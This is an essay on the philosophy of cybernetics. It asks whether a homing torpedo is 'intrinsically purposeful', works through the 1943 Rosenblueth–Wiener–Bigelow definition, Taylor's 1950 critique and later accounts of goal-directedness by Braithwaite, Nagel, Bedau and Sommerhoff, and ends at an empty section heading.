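# Whether a homing torpedo or missile has a purpose, and where that purpose could lie

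## How a homing torpedo steers

A homing torpedo changes course in response to signals from its target, usually the noise of a ship's propellers. When the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, and anyone watching would say that it is after the ship. Yet the torpedo consists of a battery, a motor, some circuits and an explosive charge, and it is hard to see which of these parts could be after anything.

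The question of whether a homing torpedo has a purpose is slightly older than the weapon's use in war. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, published in January 1943 by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, gave the target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine that is "intrinsically purposeful". Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, began with this paper. Ten years later the philosopher Hans Jonas looked for the purpose in the machine's parts, found it in none of them, and denied that the whole could have one either. Judging between these views requires knowing what the machine does.

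### Sound on two sides

Torpedo designers had discussed homing since early in the twentieth century, when ranges grew so long that a small aiming error meant a miss. According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, serious work was not possible until the electronics of the mid-1930s. The American Mark 24, which aircraft dropped against submarines, sank its first U-boat in May 1943. The German T5, which U-boats fired at convoys and their escorts, came into use that September. Both steered by the noise the target made.

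In outline, the Mark 24 steered by comparing the sound reaching hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on its left and right sides. When the source of the noise lay straight ahead, both picked up the same amount of sound. When it lay to the left, the torpedo's body partly shielded the right hydrophone, so the left signal was stronger. A circuit amplified the signals and subtracted one from the other, and a motor moved the rudder to turn the torpedo towards the stronger side. As the torpedo turned towards the source, the difference between the signals shrank and the rudder moved back towards the middle. A similar arrangement above and below controlled depth.

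The *receptor* is the part that registers the signal, here a hydrophone. The *effector* is the part that acts, here the rudder with its motor. The *error* is the difference between the present state and the state that the steering maintains. For the torpedo, it is the angle between its heading and the source of sound, so a ship 20 degrees off the nose makes an error of 20 degrees. The circuit responds to a difference in loudness that grows and shrinks with this angle, and no component registers the angle itself. The circuit would respond in the same way if something other than a ship produced the difference.

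*Negative feedback* is control in which a measured departure from some state produces a change that reduces the departure. "Negative" refers only to the direction of the correction. A University of Houston essay on the origins of cybernetics gives the example of a helmsman who compares the boat's actual direction with the intended one and, if the boat points a little to the right, turns it a little to the left. If a fitter crossed the connections in the torpedo, a ship slightly to the left would make it turn right. That turn would increase the difference between the two sides and make the torpedo turn further right. This would be positive feedback, in which a departure produces more departure.

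A homing torpedo steers through a circle of causes in which its heading affects the sound at the hydrophones, the sound affects the rudder, and the rudder affects the heading. This circle is part of what makes the torpedo look purposeful. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of control devices, illustrates this kind of circle with the cistern of a flush toilet. When the water level falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water then comes in, the float rises, and the valve shuts. In a sense the valve closes itself, since its opening sets off the events that end in its closing. Each cause in the torpedo's circle still comes before its effect, so the collision, which lies in the future, does not move the rudder.

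The word *goal* here means the state to which a piece of behaviour is directed. With the torpedo, it is easy to confuse two such states, the one in which the error is zero and the torpedo points at the sound, and the hit. American naval analysts combined them in one sentence of *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, writing that the weapon "attempts to keep headed towards [the source of the noise] until a hit occurs". Feedback keeps the torpedo headed towards the noise, and the hit ends the run. The ship is a thing and not a state, so it is usually called the *goal-object*.

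### Shells, gyroscopes and heat

An artillery shell has no such loop. Nothing on board alters its path after it leaves the barrel, so if the target moves unexpectedly, the shell still lands where the gunners expected the target to be. Wiener and Bigelow had worked on this problem for part of the war. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their anti-aircraft predictor was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of negative feedback as narrowing the gap between a current state and an intended one. Any such correction took place on the ground, where new observations could change the gun's next aim but not the path of a shell already in the air.

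The older, straight-running torpedo falls between the shell and the homing torpedo. It carries a gyroscope, a spinning wheel whose axis keeps its direction while the body around it turns. If a wave pushes the nose off course, the gyroscope detects the change and the rudder corrects it. So the torpedo has a receptor, an effector and an error, and it steers by negative feedback. But its error is measured from a course the crew set before firing. No signal from the target ship enters the loop, so if the ship turns, the torpedo stays on its set course and misses.

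In a 1950 passage quoted in an Open University course text, Wiener described the little figures that dance on top of a music box as "blind, deaf and dumb", because they follow the pattern of the mechanism and nothing outside can vary it. Unlike the figures, a straight-running torpedo responds to being knocked about, but it does not respond to the ship. A torpedo therefore needs feedback from the target in order to home, and feedback from other sources is not enough.

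Real torpedoes combined preset control with homing. A U-boat fired the German torpedo on a collision course under gyroscopic control, and homing began only when the torpedo was close enough to a source of noise. The Mark 24 kept to a fixed depth until it detected a strong enough sound. It returned to depth-keeping if it rose above about 40 feet, so that it would not attack surface ships. Someone describing the torpedo by what it was trying to do would have to say that it gave up the chase at 40 feet, while an engineer would say that a different error now controlled the rudder.

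A heat-seeking missile works on nearly the same principle as the torpedo, though its materials differ. Its receptor detects infrared radiation from a hot engine, and it steers with fins instead of a rudder. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a similar machine that uses light to strike a moving luminous object. The direction and intensity of the light control its path. They also mentioned a machine that someone has set to strike a luminous object but that is insensitive to light. Either machine may hit a stationary lamp, but only the light-sensitive one can follow a lamp that moves after the machine has started.

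### A run in numbers

Suppose a ship lies at rest, 20 degrees to the left of the torpedo's nose, and the steering removes half of the remaining error in each short time step. The error is 10 degrees after one step, 5 after two, and 2.5 after three. The corrections get smaller as the error does because the error produces them.

If the ship is moving, and its motion adds 4 degrees to the error during each step, the first step halves the error from 20 degrees to 10, and the ship's motion brings it up to 14. The next step halves 14 to 7, and the motion brings it up to 11.

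| Step | Error, ship at rest | Error, ship moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 8.38 |

The right-hand column keeps falling, more and more slowly, towards 8 degrees. It levels off there because at 8 degrees each step removes half the error, which is 4 degrees, and the ship's motion adds 4 degrees back. The error settles at 8 degrees whatever the starting angle. If the torpedo starts out pointing straight at the ship, the error rises from zero to 4 degrees, then 6, 7 and 7.5, and continues towards 8.

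In general, if the steering removes a fraction *k* of the error at each step and the ship's motion adds *d* degrees, then

next error = (1 − *k*) × present error + *d*,

and for values of *k* between 0 and 1 the error settles at *d*/*k*. With *k* at one half and *d* at 4, that gives 8. Stronger steering leaves a smaller lag (with *k* at 0.8 it is 5 degrees), though a correction that is too strong overshoots and can set the torpedo swinging from side to side.

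The model is crude because real steering is continuous and the angle that a moving ship adds changes as the distance closes. It also assumes that the torpedo corrects in proportion to the error, which not every design did. According to the Naval Submarine League history, the Bell Telephone Laboratories version of the Mark 24 set the rudder angle in proportion to the difference between the signals, but a Harvard team found that throwing the rudder hard over to one side or the other would perform equally well. The table would look different for the Harvard scheme, though the description of the torpedo as being after the ship would still fit.

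The calculation contains a present angle, a fraction and a drift, but no term for a hit. The result would be the same if the noise came from a loudspeaker on a raft. It would also be the same for a leaking cistern if the inflow replaced half of the missing water each minute and the leak let out another 4 millimetres. A shortfall of 20 millimetres would shrink to 14, then 11, then 9.5, and settle at 8.

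Good steering does not guarantee a hit either. The analysts of the German torpedo noted that a torpedo homing on a ship faster than itself will usually fall behind. It may point straight at the propellers, with zero error, until its battery runs out, and never reach the ship. They also expected most torpedoes approaching from forward of a ship to miss on the first pass, because they could not turn sharply enough. Both runs are failures if the goal is to hit the ship, but the torpedo that fell behind succeeded if the goal is the state that the feedback maintains.

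### Goals in the description, purposes in the thing

One can describe the same run in two ways. In a causal description, the left-hand signal was stronger, so the motor moved the rudder and the torpedo swung left. In a *teleological description*, which describes behaviour by its goal and leaves out the causes, the torpedo turned left in order to reach the ship. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* traces the word "teleology" to a Latin treatise of 1728, in which the philosopher Christian Wolff used it for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things.

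Describing a homing torpedo by a goal can be useful, as the work of naval analysts in the autumn of 1943 shows. They did not know exactly how the German torpedo was built, but they assumed, as a first approximation, that it always attempted to steer towards the source of noise. From that assumption they worked out its path, which was a straight line if the source stayed still and a particular curve if a ship held a steady course and speed. To judge whether a given decoy would draw the torpedo away from the ship, however, they needed a detailed picture of how it functioned, including the directions from which it could pick up sound. One can accept that the description is useful within these limits without believing that the torpedo wants anything. To call the torpedo *goal-directed* is to say that it tends to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbance, which leaves open whether anything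 has a purpose.

Whether the torpedo has a purpose depends on what kind of purpose is meant. An *extrinsic purpose* is one that a thing has only because someone made it or uses it for something, as a hammer is for driving nails. The torpedo has a purpose in that sense, and so does the unguided shell. An *intrinsic purpose* is one that a thing has of its own, as people ordinarily suppose that they have theirs. The 1943 paper uses the word "intrinsically", which makes the stronger-sounding claim, and the dispute is about that claim. The steering run doesn't settle it, because the table above shows everything a purpose requires if purpose is just control by negative feedback, but doesn't show the wish or need that someone else might think a purpose requires.

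If a homing torpedo has a purpose, it might lie in the target ship, in the sound field around the torpedo, in one part such as the hydrophone or the circuit that compares the signals, or in the way the parts interact. It might also lie outside the machine, with the people who built and fired it or with whoever is watching. These answers do not all concern the same kind of purpose. Placing it with the builders makes it extrinsic, and placing it with the observer comes close to saying that there was only ever a description. Failing to find a purpose in any of the parts counts against the torpedo's having one only if a purpose must lie in a part, or else in a whole of a kind that the torpedo is not. Jonas's argument needs that premise, and examining the parts does not supply it.

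## The 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour and the dispute over it

The claim that a homing torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful" depends on a definition of purposeful behaviour, and much of the early criticism concerned that definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues arrived at the definition by sorting behaviour into progressively narrower classes. Their critics replied that it also applies to clocks and, ultimately, to anything that comes to a stop.

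The work behind the definition began during the war. On 13 August 1940 the German air force sent almost 1,500 aircraft against British air stations and factories. According to Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), Wiener increasingly turned his attention over the next few years to the problem of destroying enemy aircraft. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, he and Bigelow learned from the anti-aircraft predictor that a machine must be goal-directed to behave as a human operator would, and that this requires negative feedback. Engineers had long used feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats. In Pickering's account, the new step was to extend the analysis of such devices as far as it would go, to organisms and human action.

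### Judging behaviour from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues began by choosing a behaviouristic method, which examines an object's inputs and outputs and ignores what lies between them. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. For a homing torpedo, the inputs include the noise of the target ship's propellers, and the outputs include the torpedo's wake and, if the run succeeds, a hole in the ship. The hydrophones, circuit and rudder motor belong instead to what they called functional study, which examines an object's structure and organisation and treats its relations with its surroundings as incidental.

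They left structure out so that they could compare machines with organisms. Organisms consist mainly of colloids and large protein molecules, and machines mainly of metal, so functional study shows deep differences between them, but behaviouristic study shows the same broad classes of behaviour in both. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, quotes a later remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. So two torpedoes with different insides would be equally purposeful if they responded to ships in the same way. Jonas's search through the parts is functional study, so it examines what the 1943 method had set aside.

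Rosenblueth and colleagues defined "behaviour" as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out that a perfectly static object therefore "behaves" if the objects around it move. A moored buoy, for example, would behave whenever a ship went past. This is only a minor objection by itself, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had already conceded that the term was too wide to be useful until adjectives narrowed it. But it does mean that the term's usefulness depends entirely on those adjectives, above all "purposeful".

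### Four divisions

The classification divides behaviour into two classes, then repeatedly divides one of the resulting classes in two. The table lists the four divisions with some of the original examples. The last column applies them to a simple homing torpedo that steers towards the current position of the noise.

| Division | What decides it | Examples | Homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object is the source of the energy in its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird | Active |
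| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | Purposeless: a clock | Purposeful |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way | Feedback: a machine that follows a moving light. Non-feedback: a frog striking at a fly | Feedback |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object heads for a future position of the goal | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse. Non-predictive: an amoeba | Non-predictive |

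The torpedo is active because its battery drives it. The sound from the ship affects the torpedo's course but does not propel it. A soaring bird is passive in this scheme because it controls energy outside itself, in the moving air.

The second division separates purposeful behaviour from behaviour that is "purposeless (or random)". Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a "final condition" in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. A torpedo's arrival at a ship easily fits this definition. The name "purposeless (or random)" fits its class less well, because the class includes clocks, whose performance Rosenblueth and colleagues described as orderly.

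They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for further signals from the fly to alter it. Yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to rule out purposeful behaviour without it, such as the frog's strike. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" both for a signal that starts an action, as the signal from the fly starts the frog's strike, and for signals that continuously adjust it, as when a machine follows a light. On this reading, all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, but teleological behaviour needs signals throughout.

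A cat that runs to where a mouse will be makes a first-order prediction, because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a still higher order. A bloodhound following a trail does not predict, since smell gives it information about space but not time. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that rats and dogs probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this limit might be one of the differences between other mammals and people. They were most interested in higher-order prediction, because it suggested increasingly complex tests of what organisms can do. The simple torpedo ranks near the bottom of the classification, next to the amoeba, so calling it "intrinsically purposeful" was not meant to imply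 that it was sophisticated.

### Why the clock fails and the torpedo passes

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that only some machines are purposeful, and gave three counterexamples to the view that all are. People design roulette wheels precisely to be purposeless. They design clocks with a purpose, but a clock's movement is not directed towards any specific final condition. They may use a gun for a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to the gun's performance, since someone can also fire it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues used a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as their example of a machine whose own behaviour is purposeful.

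The clock shows that a designer's purpose isn't enough, and the gun shows the same for a user's purpose. The objection about random firing doesn't apply to the torpedo. If a crew fired one into what they took to be an empty sea and a ship then came within range, the torpedo would turn towards it, whereas a shell fired at random would not. "Intrinsic" here means that the direction towards a goal shows in the machine's own performance and does not depend on what the user wants at the time. This is weaker than having a purpose of one's own in the way people suppose they do, because the torpedo could meet the 1943 standard even if nothing mattered to it.

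The roulette example is the least convincing of the three. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* objects that a roulette table has an obvious purpose, to produce random numbers, and that its owners would consider it a costly failure if it didn't. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that this purpose belongs to the owners, and that no single spin heads for any particular number. That is a fair reply, but it means the roulette example only repeats the point of the clock example. The wheel also fits badly into the 1943 classification because its energy comes from the croupier's hand. This makes its behaviour passive, and the classification divides only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless.

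The gun raises a harder problem. The paper's examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback include a blind machine that someone has set to strike a luminous object, and a gunner who aims at a lamp has set up just such a machine. Since a person supplied the aim in both cases, either both should count as purposeful or neither should. The definition can't separate them, because both may be interpreted as directed to a goal. Continuous feedback would separate the torpedo from both, but the definition of purposeful behaviour doesn't mention it.

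### What counts as a final condition

Jonas objected to the word "final". A clock does have a final condition, because its spring runs down and its hands stop, and an organism's final condition is death. If a goal were only the final condition of a process, a clock's goal would be to run down and an organism's goal would be to die, which is not what anyone means by purposeful behaviour.

Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded the clock because there is no specific final condition towards which its movement strives. Neither "specific" nor "strives" does much to defend their definition. Being fully unwound is a specific condition, and one could predict roughly when the clock will reach it. "Strives" would exclude the clock, but someone who already knows which movements are strivings does not need a definition of purposeful behaviour.

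Their other requirement was a definite correlation with another object or event. Taylor noted that they used the word "correlation" only once and did not define it, so he took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. In that sense the requirement excludes almost nothing. A stopped clock hangs at a definite distance from the door, and a shell that misses its target comes to rest at a definite distance from a tree. A working clock is also correlated in time with another event, since its hands reach twelve at about the time the sun is highest.

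Taken literally, the definition also implies that no torpedo could ever fail, because whatever state it ended in would be its goal. A torpedo that never catches a faster ship may end its run on the sea bed, and under the definition that would be success. A purpose has to be something that behaviour can fall short of. A thermostat, a standard example of negative feedback, raises the opposite difficulty. It holds a room near a set temperature for as long as it runs, and no last state of the room is its goal.

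Rosenblueth and colleagues could not have meant that the goal is just whatever happens last. They probably meant a state that the behaviour would reach if all went well. But to say what "going well" means for a torpedo, one has to know its goal already. One can easily answer with what the navy wanted, but then the definition depends on the navy's purpose, which it was supposed to do without. Taylor similarly complained that it is difficult to pick out the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

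### The exchange of 1950

*Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the 1943 paper, printed Taylor's criticism of it seven years later. By then Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made the paper's ideas famous, and Taylor gave this as his reason for returning to an essay whose significance had not been wholly apparent when it came out. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the October 1950 issue with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and Taylor answered with a rejoinder.

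Taylor objected to the criteria for purposeful behaviour, the definition of behaviour, the word "correlation" and the idea that a system may reach a final condition. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that there seemed to be little in their paper to which he did not emphatically object. He also criticised their concept of the vague as opposed to the general. A general term applies to many things, as "vehicle" does, while a vague term leaves it unclear which things it applies to. The definition of purposeful behaviour is extremely general if it covers clocks, shells and corpses, and vague if nobody can tell whether it does. The 1943 paper is open to both complaints, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had themselves admitted in it that their definition was vague and, as it stood, "operationally largely meaningless".

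Rosenblueth and colleagues had nevertheless kept the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. They argued that a person who picks up a glass of water to drink selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order, since the muscles follow automatically. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They cited experiments in which electrical stimulation of the brain's motor regions produces movement but does not reproduce a voluntary action. They took this to mean that the experimenter triggers the output without triggering a purpose.

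The argument from voluntary acts, if it succeeds, shows that some purposes are real, but not that the torpedo has one. People know about their own voluntary acts partly by performing them, and Taylor observed in his rejoinder that an agent need not watch his own behaviour to infer his purpose. The behaviouristic method allows only observation from outside, so the example meant to justify the concept of purpose depends on a kind of knowledge that the method excludes and that nobody has about a torpedo. The observation that a person can reach one goal through different movements does apply to a torpedo, which can reach a ship by turning left or right. Whether this similarity in behaviour amounts to a shared purpose is the point in dispute.

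In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener changed the classification. Nahas reports that they allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, and gave the movements of a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. Neither object supplies its own energy. The earth's magnetic field turns the compass needle, and someone has to spin the wheel.

The fair wheel and the weighted wheel both come to rest, so both have a final condition. Where the fair wheel stops depends on how hard the croupier spins it, while the weighted wheel, if it is mounted upright, tends to stop with its heavy side down however hard it is spun. A specific final condition might therefore be better defined as a state that a thing tends to reach from many different starting points. This definition would exclude the fair wheel and also the aimed gun, whose shell lands somewhere else if the barrel starts at a different angle. It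 would not exclude Jonas's clock, which runs down however far it has been wound and whatever time it shows.

The revision also makes the word "purposeful" less informative. If a compass needle is purposeful, calling a torpedo purposeful no longer marks it off as a special kind of machine, as it seemed to in 1943. Rosenblueth and Wiener had responded to the objection that their definition covered too much by widening it further. They could accept this because they did not think purposefulness was rare. But a magnet and perhaps a planet would then qualify on the same terms, and anyone who wanted to know what sets a homing torpedo apart would have to look to feedback.

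Rosenblueth and Wiener also defended the concept more broadly as useful to science. They held that the methods that work for machines are also the fruitful ones for studying people and animals, and they saw no important difference between analysing a car whose driver follows a man and analysing one whose mechanical controls make it follow him. This defence has some merit, since the 1943 paper had compared badly damped feedback with a certain hand tremor and drawn a hypothesis about the brain from the comparison. But a classification can be useful because it groups things that move alike, and two things can move alike when only one has a purpose. Usefulness is a reason for scientists to keep using the word, though it does not answer someone who accepts every prediction and still doubts that the torpedo has a purpose.

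Rosenblueth and Wiener had also rebuked Taylor for never saying what he thought purposiveness was. In his rejoinder he accepted the rebuke, though he did not think the omission weakened his criticisms. He then argued that behaviour is purposeful only if the thing behaving desires some future outcome and believes that its behaviour will help to bring it about. A man who walks to the kitchen for a drink wants the drink and believes there is one in the kitchen. On this account, a torpedo's left turn has no purpose, however closely it follows the ship, because the torpedo has no desires or beliefs.

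Taylor's account solves the problem of the final condition by defining the goal as whatever the agent desires, whether or not it comes about. The clock has no desire to run down, and people who know they will die do not usually have death as their goal. The account also allows for failure, because a man may want a drink and find none in the kitchen.

The difficulty with Taylor's account is how to decide what has beliefs. Taylor did not want to limit purposes to conscious deliberation, so he used "belief" in a broad sense. If a man sits down and the chair collapses, we can say he believed it would hold him, even though he had not thought about the chair at all. Taylor treated desire in much the same way. But if a man can believe something without thinking of it, and his sitting down is the evidence that he believed it, someone who thinks the torpedo has a purpose can ask why its turning left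 is not evidence that it believes the ship is to the left. Taylor could reasonably answer, as most people would, that the man is the kind of thing that has beliefs, and that his surprise when the chair collapsed would show this. His account would then exclude the torpedo only by relying on a prior judgement about which things have minds.

Taylor also disputed the novelty of the cybernetic view. In 1917 the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed what Taylor called a virtually identical thesis, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Nahas traces the 1943 account to the same school of philosophers and psychologists, and notes that Wiener knew Perry from graduate school at Harvard.

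### Whether feedback rescues the definition

In the closing pages of their paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted the term "teleological" to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and claimed that this made the term more precise. It does, but the problem with their first definition remains. They defined the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose". This relies on the same word, "interpreted", that caused the trouble in the first definition, because an observer has to choose a goal before there is any error to measure.

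A footnote in Taylor's paper contains a way to avoid this, though he did not offer it as a repair. He restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. An engineer could test for this from outside by playing a sound from various directions to a torpedo in a tank and recording which way it tried to turn. The direction of sound that produces no correction is a fact about the torpedo, and the engineer can find it without knowing what the weapon is for or opening it up.

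The model of a steering run gives the same result, with *k* again the fraction of the error removed by steering at each step. For a shell in flight *k* is zero, so if the target's motion adds 4 degrees at each step, an error of 20 degrees becomes 24, then 28, then 32. An ordinary clock that is five minutes slow also has a *k* of zero, because nothing in it responds to the error. A radio-controlled clock corrects itself using a time signal, so it passes the test for feedback. The test therefore separates some clocks from others, regardless of whether they run down. On this point, the objection that the definition covers everything no longer holds.

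Whether behaviour "may be interpreted" as purposeful is therefore partly a matter of fact and partly the observer's choice. The observer chooses which quantity to follow, such as the angle to the noise, the distance to the ship or the charge in the battery, but not whether the torpedo corrects that quantity. Someone who interprets a working torpedo as trying to avoid ships will predict turns that it does not make. Other interpretations are harder to rule out. A test with a decoy would distinguish "it is trying to reach the ship" from "it is trying to keep the noise ahead", and would support the second description, though it sounds less purposeful.

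Nahas reaches a compatible reading from the 1943 paper's claim that purposefulness is quite independent of causality. He finds the claim odd and considers three interpretations. It might contrast ordinary causes with the circular kind found in feedback, but the claim is about purposefulness in general, which in the 1943 scheme includes behaviour without continuous feedback. It might mean that talk of purpose only describes and never explains. He thinks it most likely means that purpose belongs to the behaviouristic way of studying a thing and causality to the functional way. On that interpretation, an investigator chooses the point of view but not what the torpedo does when seen from it.

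The repaired definition covers fewer cases than the original. It excludes the frog's strike, which nothing corrects once it has begun, although Rosenblueth and colleagues called the strike purposeful and most people would agree that the frog is after the fly. It also excludes the blind machine, which matters little. It still includes the thermostat, the cistern and the radio-controlled clock. The torpedo meets the definition because it restores a bearing after a disturbance, which makes it goal-directed in the neutral sense. Taylor could accept all of this and still deny that the torpedo has a purpose, because the definition does not require a desire.

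## What separates homing from falling or coming to rest

Marbles and pendulums, like homing torpedoes, can recover from a disturbance. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after someone pushes it up the side, and a pendulum comes back to rest after a gust of wind sets it swinging. Nobody supposes that the marble has a goal. Unless the torpedo does something that the marble doesn't, we learn very little about it by calling it goal-directed.

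### A pull and a signal

Jonas contrasted two torpedoes that might both end up against the same steel ship. Magnetism pulls the first through the water. The stimulus supplies the energy of the response, so a stronger magnet pulls harder. The second has its own battery-powered motor, and a magnetic signal from the ship only steers it. Here the stimulus acts as a message, and its strength does not fix the strength of the effect.

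An engineer could tell these torpedoes apart without any view about purposes. The steered torpedo stops if its battery goes flat, and turns away from the ship if a fitter crosses two wires. The pulled torpedo needs no battery and has no wires to cross. Acoustic torpedoes are the steered kind.

The remark about strength needs qualifying, because the Bell version of the Mark 24 did turn its rudder further when the difference between the signals was larger, though the Harvard scheme did not. Homing still differs from magnetic attraction because the designers could choose how the rudder responded to the signals, whereas nobody can choose how hard a given magnet pulls on a given piece of steel at a given distance.

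*A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an account of the ideas behind cybernetics, makes a similar point about machines and organisms in general, describing the problem as one of "signals in closed paths", in which information goes round the circuit and energy is irrelevant. Energy does matter in one respect, though. The ship's noise is a signal to the torpedo only because something other than the noise powers the turn.

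A planet resembles the pulled torpedo because the sun's gravity acts on it directly. No part of the planet detects where the sun is and then uses a separate energy supply to move. The same is true of a compass needle and the magnetic field, although Rosenblueth and Wiener agreed in 1950 to call the needle's movement purposeful.

Responding to a signal is not enough for homing, however. A mousetrap responds to a light touch with the energy of its own spring, then stops whether or not it has caught the mouse. The Templeton Foundation, describing a research programme on goal-directedness, contrasts the knee-jerk reflex with a homing torpedo, which responds to changes in the target ship's position. The programme's question is whether an experiment could distinguish reflexes from goal-directed behaviour in general. Most attempts to distinguish them have started from two features of behaviour.

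### Persistence and plasticity

*Persistence* is returning to a course after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is reaching the same end from many starting points or by different routes. A homing torpedo is persistent because it turns back towards its target ship after a current pushes it aside. It is also plastic because it can reach the ship whether a crew launches it from the ship's left or right. Both abilities have limits, since a torpedo launched too far away cannot detect the ship's sound.

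The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). On his account, behaviour is plastic if it would reach its goal in a range of circumstances, so a single run cannot show plasticity. A torpedo that goes straight ahead and hits a stationary ship has taken a path that a shell could have taken. To find out whether the torpedo's behaviour is plastic, someone has to move the ship or the launching point and fire again.

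In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau explains persistence and plasticity by distinguishing deflecting forces from restoring forces. Behaviour is persistent if, within limits, restoring forces eventually balance the deflecting ones. It is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction. For the torpedo, a current or a turn by the ship acts as the deflecting force, and the rudder provides the restoring force.

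A planet fails this test. If a passing star pushed the earth into a slightly different orbit, the earth would stay there, because nothing would bring it back to the old one. A marble in a bowl passes easily, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push from any direction.

The model of a steering run also fits a marble in a bowl of thick syrup. The marble's distance from the bottom might halve every second, and if someone keeps the bowl slightly tilted, the marble settles a little to one side, just as the torpedo lags behind a moving ship. An observer who saw only the numbers from each couldn't tell which came from the weapon.

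Bedau uses the term *equilibrium problem* for the task of finding a condition that excludes such cases. An equilibrium here is a steady state to which a system tends to return. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directedness, admitted that they apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

Nagel thought that accepting marbles as goal-directed would make the concept superfluous, because it would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that broken machines would then have the wrong goals. For example, a torpedo with crossed wires turns away from the noise until its tail points at the ship, and it returns to that heading whenever something disturbs it, provided that its hydrophones can still pick up the noise. Judged by persistence and plasticity alone, this torpedo works properly and has the goal of avoiding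 ships, even though the navy would consider it a faulty weapon.

### Matching the response to the surroundings

Gerd Sommerhoff offered a more exact account in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He wanted to explain how "blind, stupid" atoms that obey the laws of physics come to form wholes with purpose-like activities. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby copied Sommerhoff's sentence about this into his notebook in January 1952, and ashby.info reproduces the entry.

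Sommerhoff's central idea was *directive correlation*. It relates four things at three successive times, *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂. An initial circumstance *C* at *t*₀ affects both a circumstance in the surroundings, *E*, and a response, *R*, at *t*₁. The goal is a later condition, *G*, at *t*₂. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to *G*, if two things are true:

1. If *C* had been different, within some range, both *E* and *R* would have been different.
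2. Every pair of *E* and *R* that would have resulted leads to *G*, and mismatched pairs do not.

| Sommerhoff's term | Symbol | For a homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| Coenetic variable (the common cause) | *C* | Compass direction of the ship at the start |
| Environmental variable | *E* | Compass direction of the ship a moment later |
| Response | *R* | Heading of the torpedo a moment later |
| Focal condition (the goal) | *G* | The torpedo reaches the ship |

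Suppose a slow ship might lie north-west, north or north-east of the torpedo. Pairing these three directions with the same three headings gives nine combinations. Only three lead towards a hit, and a working homing torpedo produces those three. A straight-running torpedo set to go north goes north in every case, so it fails the first condition because *C* changes *E* but not *R*.

This improves on the 1943 definition in two ways. Nobody has to interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal, because the definition mentions only what would happen in various circumstances. The goal also does not have to be where the process ends up, so a clock that runs down is less of a problem. The collision at *t*₂ does not cause the heading to match the ship's direction, since *C* explains the match. Ashby evidently found the definition useful, since he was restating it in set theory in 1958, according to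 the index of his notebooks on ashby.info (under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*).

The definition applies to a system over a stretch of time, so it distinguishes more cases than it first appears to. A gun crew that sees a ship to the north-west and swings the barrel north-west satisfies it, because the ship's current position affects both where the ship will be and where the gun points. This correlation ends when the shell leaves the barrel, but with a homing torpedo it continues during the run.

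Someone still has to choose *G*, and the choice can change whether a torpedo satisfies the definition. A torpedo that follows a decoy still satisfies it if *G* is pointing at the source of the noise, but not if *G* is reaching the ship, because the torpedo's heading now varies with the decoy's position instead of the ship's.

The marble also satisfies the definition. Let *C* be the point where someone releases it, *E* its position a moment later, *R* the sideways force on it, and *G* its arrival at the bottom. A marble released on the left is still on the left a moment later, and the force pushes it to the right. One released on the right is still on the right, and the force pushes it to the left. Both combinations of position and force lead to the bottom, but a position on the left with a force to the left would not.

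### Nagel's independence condition

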